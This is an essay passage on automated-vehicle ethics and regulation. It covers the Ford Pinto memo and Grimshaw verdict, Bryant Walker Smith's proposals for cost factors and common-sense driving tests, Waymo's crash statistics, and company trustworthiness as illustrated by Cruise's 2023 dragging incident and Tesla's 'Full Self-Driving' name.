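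The memo became famous through Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977). According to the article, Ford rushed the Pinto into production, learned from crash tests that rear-end collisions easily ruptured the fuel system, and built the car anyway because the assembly line was ready. The article put the resulting deaths at 500, which it called a conservative estimate. Many people concluded that Ford had calculated it was cheaper to let Pinto owners burn than to fix their cars.

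According to *Posts Tagged 'Ford'* on Overlawyered, a blog critical of litigation, the law professor Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that the memo concerned American cars in general, not the Pinto specifically. The heading above its calculation refers to fuel leaking in a rollover test, not in rear-end crashes, and the calculation covers 12.5 million cars and light trucks, far more than Ford's production of one model. Ford had prepared the memo for the federal safety regulator, which had published a value of about $200,000 per death.

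The memo also did not decide the best-known Pinto trial, because the jury never saw it. The case arose from a crash in May 1972, when a new Pinto stalled on a California freeway and a car that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles an hour hit it from behind. The Pinto's fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

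The jury had other evidence of Ford's reasoning, described in the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Ford's engineers had written a report on the savings from postponing even minimal fixes to the fuel system. Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew of the danger and went ahead to save money. A stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space would have cost $15.30 per car and made the tank safe in a crash like this one. The court was reviewing a verdict against Ford, so it read the evidence in the light most favorable to the plaintiffs, but Ford's conduct looks bad even without the memo.

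The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that amount. Newspapers have sometimes reported that Ford had to pay the $125 million, an error that the law firm Horvitz & Levy (2010) corrected in a *Los Angeles Times* story. Ford recalled 1.5 million Pintos in June 1978. The Center for Auto Safety's *Attachments B* credits the recall to a federal investigation, which followed the center's own petition, the magazine article and publicity over the verdict.

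The Pinto's relative danger depends on the comparison. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites figures from a later criminal trial showing that the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars on the road, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. For deaths in rear-end crashes with fire, however, another Ford analysis put the Pinto's rate about 22% above that of other small cars. Schwartz warned against reading much into that gap, partly because the comparison included the Volkswagen Beetle, which has its fuel tank in front. The Pinto may have been typical of small cars overall but more vulnerable than most when hit from behind.

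In a similar case against General Motors, a jury awarded $4.9 billion in 1999 over a fuel tank fire in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. According to FindLaw's *Gas Tank Fires*, one of the critical questions was what the company knew when it designed the car. The plaintiffs' lawyers relied on an internal memo that put the cost of deaths in fuel fires at $2.40 per car, compared with $8.59 for a safer design. The punitive damages later fell to around $1 billion, still far more than Ford had paid.

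### Code as the next memo

Smith inferred that an automated vehicle's code could become the next such memo. If the merging car caused a serious crash, a lawyer for the injured driver could show the jury that the company had entered 0.5 for its customer's delay, and that the car would otherwise have waited. The company could reply that every driver trades some safety for time, and that its software did so more carefully than most people do. That reply is reasonable, but it resembles the one that cost the carmakers so much in court.

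Companies get mixed signals from the law. Two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, the California Supreme Court issued an opinion that encouraged manufacturers to weigh a design's advantages against its disadvantages. But according to *Polishing up the Pinto*, Schwartz believed that many companies hesitate to do this because jurors still find it unconscionable.

Casey (2017) argues in *Amoral Machines* that the debate over robot ethics has overlooked how legal incentives shape the behavior of profit-maximizing companies. If juries punish a written cost factor, such a company has a reason not to write one down. It could instead let the system learn its own balance, so lawyers would find no written factor, such as 0.5, to show the jury. The passengers and the people around them would face the same trade-off, but nobody outside the company could easily check it.

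Smith proposed public discussion of these judgments, shared data and official cost factors. Shared data would help companies estimate probabilities, especially of rare events, which no company can estimate well from its own fleet alone. Official cost factors would let a company say that it had applied society's valuation instead of its own. The Pinto gives some reason to doubt that this would satisfy the public, since Ford's $200,000 was close to the regulator's figure and people were outraged anyway. But few of them had heard of that figure before the scandal. Public discussion matters most of the three because people might be more willing to accept an official number if they had debated it first.

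Participants in that discussion would have to decide whose risk counts. They would need to choose whether a cost factor for injury gives a passenger's broken leg the same weight as a cyclist's. A cost factor for delay also weighs the passengers' time against other people's safety. The question of whose risk counts, which is also part of the trolley debate, remains in Smith's approach, but it changes from which person dies to how a fleet should distribute many small risks.

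People may find the new form easier to answer. In the surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, participants wanted other people's cars to sacrifice their passengers but preferred a car that would protect them. Krügel, a researcher in Ingolstadt, helped run a representative German survey that asked about driving maneuvers under risk instead of certain death. Participants said they were willing to accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users, though they might choose differently when buying a car.

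### Testing for common sense

Smith later worked with the rulebook researchers Censi and Emilio Frazzoli, the psychologist Julian De Freitas and two others on how a regulator might check a car's behavior. Their article, *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. A driving test samples only a few situations, but we let people drive after passing one because we presume they have the common sense to handle the rest. Smith and his coauthors argue that we probably should not presume the same of automated vehicles, so the vehicles' common sense needs a separate test.

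The researchers kept one feature of the trolley cases, which is that a difficult situation can reveal how a driver sets priorities. They changed the premises to suit ordinary roads and proposed looking for behavior with six qualities:

- **Safe:** it does not harm people or expose them to unreasonable risk.
- **Predictable:** others can anticipate it from what the car has done before.
- **Reasonable:** it does not offend people's sense of logic or justice.
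- **Uniform:** it treats situations alike when they seem alike.
- **Comfortable:** it is smooth, both physically and psychologically.
- **Explainable:** people can follow an account of what caused it.

These qualities can conflict, as when a car brakes sharply for a shape that may be a child. The article does not assume that every situation has one right answer. A car might put safety first, traffic rules second and the flow of traffic third, but it also needs a way to determine when to break a rule and by how much. This approach is close to a rulebook and requires the same decisions about priority.

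Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also argue that assessors should examine how a vehicle behaves among other road users, as well as whether its hardware and software are reliable. Before such a test can show that a car passes too close to cyclists, someone must decide how close is too close.

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts about such a decision. An automated vehicle is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty for now, and the car cannot detect a safe place to pass. If it keeps its current speed, the passenger will arrive on time.

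The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. The researchers used their answers to develop a framework that lets a car break the law when strict compliance would undermine important values and there is a good enough reason to break it. Gerdes is stricter. He would let a car cross a double yellow line to avoid a collision, but not merely because human drivers do so. On his view, this car should probably stay behind the cyclist.

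The interviews cannot settle that disagreement. The researchers found their experts through professional contacts and referrals, and 12 of the 18 worked in universities. The experts' answers show which considerations specialists think are relevant, but not how much delay a passenger should accept for a cyclist's safety.

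## How safe is safe enough, and whether companies can be believed

A rule about passing cyclists matters only after someone has let the car onto the road, and Smith considers that earlier decision the fundamental ethical question. Crashes kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States. Automated vehicles could one day reduce that number, but they will kill some people along the way. If a company holds its cars back until they are much better, people will keep dying in ordinary crashes in the meantime. If it releases them early, they may kill people who would otherwise have lived, and a few bad crashes could turn the public against a technology that would have saved many more. Smith asked "How safe is safe enough?", or how to balance caution against urgency.

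### How many miles it takes

Judging whether automated cars are safe enough requires a way to measure their safety. Smith made a rough attempt in his 2012 blog post, estimating that Americans had about 11 million crashes in 2009, including those not reported to the police. Each crash involved an average of 1.7 vehicles. Americans drove about three trillion miles that year, which works out to one crashed vehicle every 160,000 miles.

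He then assumed that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If a car crashes exactly as often as the average human driver, its chance of covering m miles without a crash is

P(no crash) = e^(−m/160,000)

| Miles driven | Chance of no crash at the human rate |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 200,000 | 29% |
| 737,000 | 1% |

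Google's cars had reportedly driven 1,000 miles without human intervention and about 200,000 miles with occasional help from safety drivers. Even if they had driven the 200,000 miles unaided and without a crash, an average driver would have a 29% chance of doing the same. A car would have to drive 737,000 miles without a crash to show with 99% confidence that it was safer than the average driver. Smith gave the figure as 725,000, probably because he rounded the crash rate differently. For fatal crashes, he put the minimum at 300 million miles, which implies that the average vehicle is in a fatal crash about once every 65 million miles.

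These distances assume no crashes. A single crash would raise the first one from 737,000 miles to about 1.06 million. The miles also have to be representative, and Smith did not know whether Google's cars had encountered a typical share of city traffic, extreme weather and unusual events.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has driven far enough for a serious comparison. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

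| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

Waymo raised the injury figure for human drivers because the police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

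The page has no separate result for deaths because Waymo has not driven far enough to produce a statistically significant one. The last row combines deaths with serious injuries, and its 95% reduction means Waymo had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. At the national rate implied by Smith's 2012 estimate, human drivers covering the same distance would be in only about four fatal crashes, and by luck alone they would be in two or fewer about one time in five. Waymo's cars very probably kill fewer people per mile too, given how rarely they injure anyone seriously, but they have not yet driven enough miles to show this directly.

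Waymo also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The results are encouraging, but a company's simulation of its own software is weaker evidence than the miles it has driven on real roads.

The comparison leaves out freeways, and the human average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Beating that average benefits the public, but it does not show that the car drives better than a sober, attentive person. Analysts quoted in Quartz (2026) also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

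The Insurance Institute study by Teoh and colleagues independently reached a similar result over about 50 million Waymo miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The study counted all police-reportable crashes, including those without injuries. However, Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) noted that Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin. The study's data ended in 2024, and Waymo's own figures for Austin through June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes.

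Waymo does not treat any of this as proof that its cars are safe enough. It decides that before release, using a safety case, which is a developer's argument, supported by evidence, that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The crash record later serves as a check on that argument, but it comes too late to inform the first release of a new system.

### Whether waiting costs lives

Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model to argue for urgency. In the model, releasing cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

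Comparing early and late release of automated vehicles leaves out the other ways a country could reduce road deaths in the meantime. Smith (2026) made this point to the US Senate Commerce Committee on February 4, 2026, in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*. He told the senators that he could not yet hail a robotaxi in Toronto, Sydney or London, but that he could "cross the street" there. About 100 Americans die on the roads every day. Other wealthy countries reduced their traffic deaths over the 15 years in which American deaths rose, and driving in the United States is now twice as dangerous per mile as in Canada or Australia. As a South Carolinian, Smith is ten times more likely to die in a crash than his friends in the United Kingdom.

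The tenfold figure compares one state with a whole country, and it may partly reflect how much South Carolinians drive. The twofold figure avoids both problems. If Americans drove as much as they do now but at Canada's death rate, about 50 fewer people would die each day. Waymo estimates that it has prevented 55 crashes involving serious injury or death in its entire history. Its contribution will grow from a fleet that is still small, but for now, measures that other countries already use could save more lives.

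Waymo replies that society does not have to choose between automated cars and measures such as lower speeds and safer roads. It says that private investors pay for its cars and that those measures would make riding in them safer too. Smith agrees with much of this. He would not advise any community to ban automated vehicles, and he would tell it to be "concerned about automated driving but terrified about conventional driving." But he disputes that the public gets automated vehicles for free, because local officials give the companies maps of schools and information about special events, and emergency crews wake sleeping passengers and move stuck cars.

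Smith had already linked the two kinds of driving in *Regulation and the Risk of Inaction*, a 2015 chapter that Smith summarizes in his list of publications. He proposed four pairs of strategies for governments:

- **Compensate the injured**, by expanding public insurance and making private insurance work better.
- **Make companies share information.** They should back requests for new laws with data, and defend a safety case in public before they sell a system.
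- **Simplify the problem**, by limiting how long outdated systems stay on the road and by not demanding that a car handle every conceivable emergency.
- **Expect more of conventional driving**, by enforcing traffic law against human drivers and considering whether carmakers should pay for every crash involving their cars.

He supported the last pair with a calculation. A pedestrian steps off the curb and walks at 1.4 meters a second toward the path of a car three meters away, so the driver has about 2.1 seconds to stop. An average driver, who takes one second to react and brakes at 5 meters per second squared, can stop in time only at about 20 kilometers an hour (13 miles an hour) or less. An automated vehicle that reacts in half the time and brakes at 7 meters per second squared could stop in time from about 40 kilometers an hour. Smith concluded that if automated vehicles seem slow on a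 residential street, perhaps human drivers should be going even slower.

### Why Smith asks about the company

A regulator cannot determine from any of this whether to allow a system that has not yet driven millions of miles. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, Smith (2026) told three senators that regulators therefore need a realistic way to predict such a system's safety, and that the best proxy is the trustworthiness of the company behind it.

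Smith had been making this argument for years. In slides titled *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company* (Smith, 2019), he rejected the common question of whether the public trusts the technology, because people are fickle, what they say differs from what they do, and marketing will sway them. He found it no easier to answer whether they *should* trust it, because future technologies do not exist yet. People can, however, already examine how the company behaves. Smith also considers the company the vehicle's driver, since it acts through its software and the employees who assist the cars remotely.

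His outline of *The Trustworthy Company*, an article forthcoming in the Georgetown Law Journal, sets a test with three parts:

- **The company shares its safety philosophy.** It explains what it is doing, why it believes this to be reasonably safe, and why the public can believe it.
- **It makes a promise to the public.** It will market only what it reasonably believes to be safe, be candid about its limitations and failures, and make things right when it fails.
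- **It keeps that promise.** It manages public expectations, supervises the product for its whole life, and mitigates harms "promptly, fully, and publicly".

A company's trustworthiness is an imperfect proxy for its safety. A company can be honest or secretive whatever the quality of its software, and a skilled publicist can make it seem candid when it isn't. Smith gives examples of companies that behaved badly, but no data showing that trustworthy companies have fewer crashes. A long crash record, where one exists, is better evidence of how a system has performed. But Waymo's record combines many versions of its software, so it doesn't show how safe the newest one is. To judge that version, the public still has to rely on how carefully the company tests and how honestly it reports.

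### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit. Cruise's response shows how the test works. The company later published the technical cause. The software had tracked the pedestrian correctly until the collision, but then it mistook the impact for a side collision and pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. It also failed to recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane.

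By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day, Cruise met with the San Francisco mayor's office, the California Department of Motor Vehicles and the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Cruise's representatives played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but they did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

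Cruise treated reporters worse. Before its staff knew about the dragging, it had issued a statement and started showing reporters a shorter video of the crash. Once they knew, it did not update the statement or share the full video. On October 24, California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" mentality toward regulators, and a fixation on correcting early reports that the robotaxi had caused the crash. But it found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators.

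In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith thought the report's details were more damning than its conclusion. He argued that, whatever happened with the regulators, Cruise misled the public and at some point did so intentionally. The company decided not to correct its statement, and its head of communications said at the time that it had "no obligation to share anything with the press." Smith also noticed how little the report covered General Motors, which owned Cruise and was another client of the firm that wrote the report. Cruise had mentioned the dragging in a written report to NHTSA only after General Motors urged it to.

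Smith also objected to talk of "restoring" trust, which assumes that Cruise once had it and blurs the difference between being trusted and being trustworthy. He thought the company should have asked what it must do to earn trust. The technical appendix did not help, because Cruise had redacted even the number of cameras on its cars.

Cruise said it had removed only confidential business information from the appendix. It accepted all of the law firm's findings, apologized to the pedestrian and the public, updated its software and promised to follow every recommendation. Its chief executive left, as did eleven other people, including several senior leaders. Smith expects some of these things of a company that fails, but most of them came after California had taken away Cruise's permits. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation,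 and paid $500,000. The admission does not refute the law firm's finding, which concerned the meetings on October 3, but it makes the firm's lenient view of the company harder to accept.

Smith also criticized retellings of the story. Saying "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" leaves out the human driver who hit her and fled, and he thought that omission was as unjustified as the one in Cruise's first statement.

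### What Tesla calls its system

Smith's dispute with Tesla concerns the duty to manage public expectations. Tesla sells a driver assistance system called "Full Self-Driving", although its user must keep watching the road. Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, documents a broad consensus among developers and regulators, including Tesla itself, that "self-driving" correctly describes only a system whose user does not need to pay attention.

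He had objected to the name long before. In Stanford CIS's *Tesla has a huge incentive to deploy self-driving tech*, he said a "full" system would let him fall asleep in Manhattan while it drove him to the mountains of Maine in winter. He feared the name would make people overconfident and damage the whole industry's credibility. Elsewhere he said it was more than misleading and "could be called fraudulent".

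Smith (2021), in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, argued that Tesla was testing an automated driving system on public roads without following California's testing rules. Those rules cover systems that are still in development, even when a human driver sits behind the wheel for safety. Together, his two arguments imply that Tesla is either developing a self-driving system on public roads, in which case the testing rules apply, or selling only driver assistance, in which case the name is wrong.

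Tesla's customers may not be confused, however. *California Law Tries To Force Tesla To Rename 'FSD' Product*, a blog post about a state law aimed at the name, accepts that the product does not drive itself and that the public and legislators misunderstand it, but questions whether buyers do. Smith's evidence is about what the industry means by "self-driving", so it cannot show what owners believe. But his test requires a promise to the public, which includes the people who share the road with Tesla's customers.

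Smith is also troubled by Tesla's handling of crash data. In his written answers to the senators, he described a 2019 crash in which a driver relying on Tesla's assistance system went through a stop sign, killed one person and seriously injured another. Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data from the car, and acknowledged having the data on its servers only after an independent expert recovered them from the vehicle. In February 2026, a judge upheld a jury verdict against Tesla that included $200 million in punitive damages. The victims could sue only because they were not bound by a Tesla customer contract, which would have sent them to private arbitration. Smith calls forced arbitration a betrayal of trust, partly because it keeps the public from learning about widespread problems.

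### Who checks the promise

A safety case could hold a company to its promise, but only if outsiders examine it and the company keeps it current. Smith told the Senate that safety is "a marriage, not a wedding". He wants others to question the safety case and the company to update it routinely, because vehicles stay on the road for decades and can outlast the companies that made them.

Waymo's response to a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025 shows what an outsider might catch. When traffic signals failed, its cars sent so many requests for help that they overwhelmed the remote staff and contributed to gridlock. A federal advisory committee on which Smith was vice-chair had warned of this kind of failure a year earlier. Smith credited Waymo with publicly explaining what had gone wrong and what it was changing. But he noted that it had described the outage as "an event of this magnitude",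 when it had affected one part of one city and only a couple of thousand automated vehicles were operating there. An earthquake or a regional blackout would be far worse, and he argues that a credible safety case has to plan for one.

Smith doubts that NHTSA can do this checking with its present staff. The agency has about as many employees as one Amazon warehouse, and its automated driving team is smaller than the staff of one McDonald's. Recent cuts hit that team especially hard. He asked Congress for more money and experts, including people who are good at finding flaws in arguments.

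In February 2026, the House of Representatives was considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require manufacturers to develop safety cases and would override some state laws. Supporters of this preemption expect it to give companies certainty and help them compete abroad. Smith predicted years of litigation instead, and listed a dozen questions that the bill's wording left open. One was whether the safety case had to cover only the moment of sale and, if so, whether a state could require a company to update it.

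He also argued that states need to keep the power to order unsafe vehicles and drivers off the road. California had used that power against Cruise three weeks after the crash, and Cruise did not file its federal recall until November.
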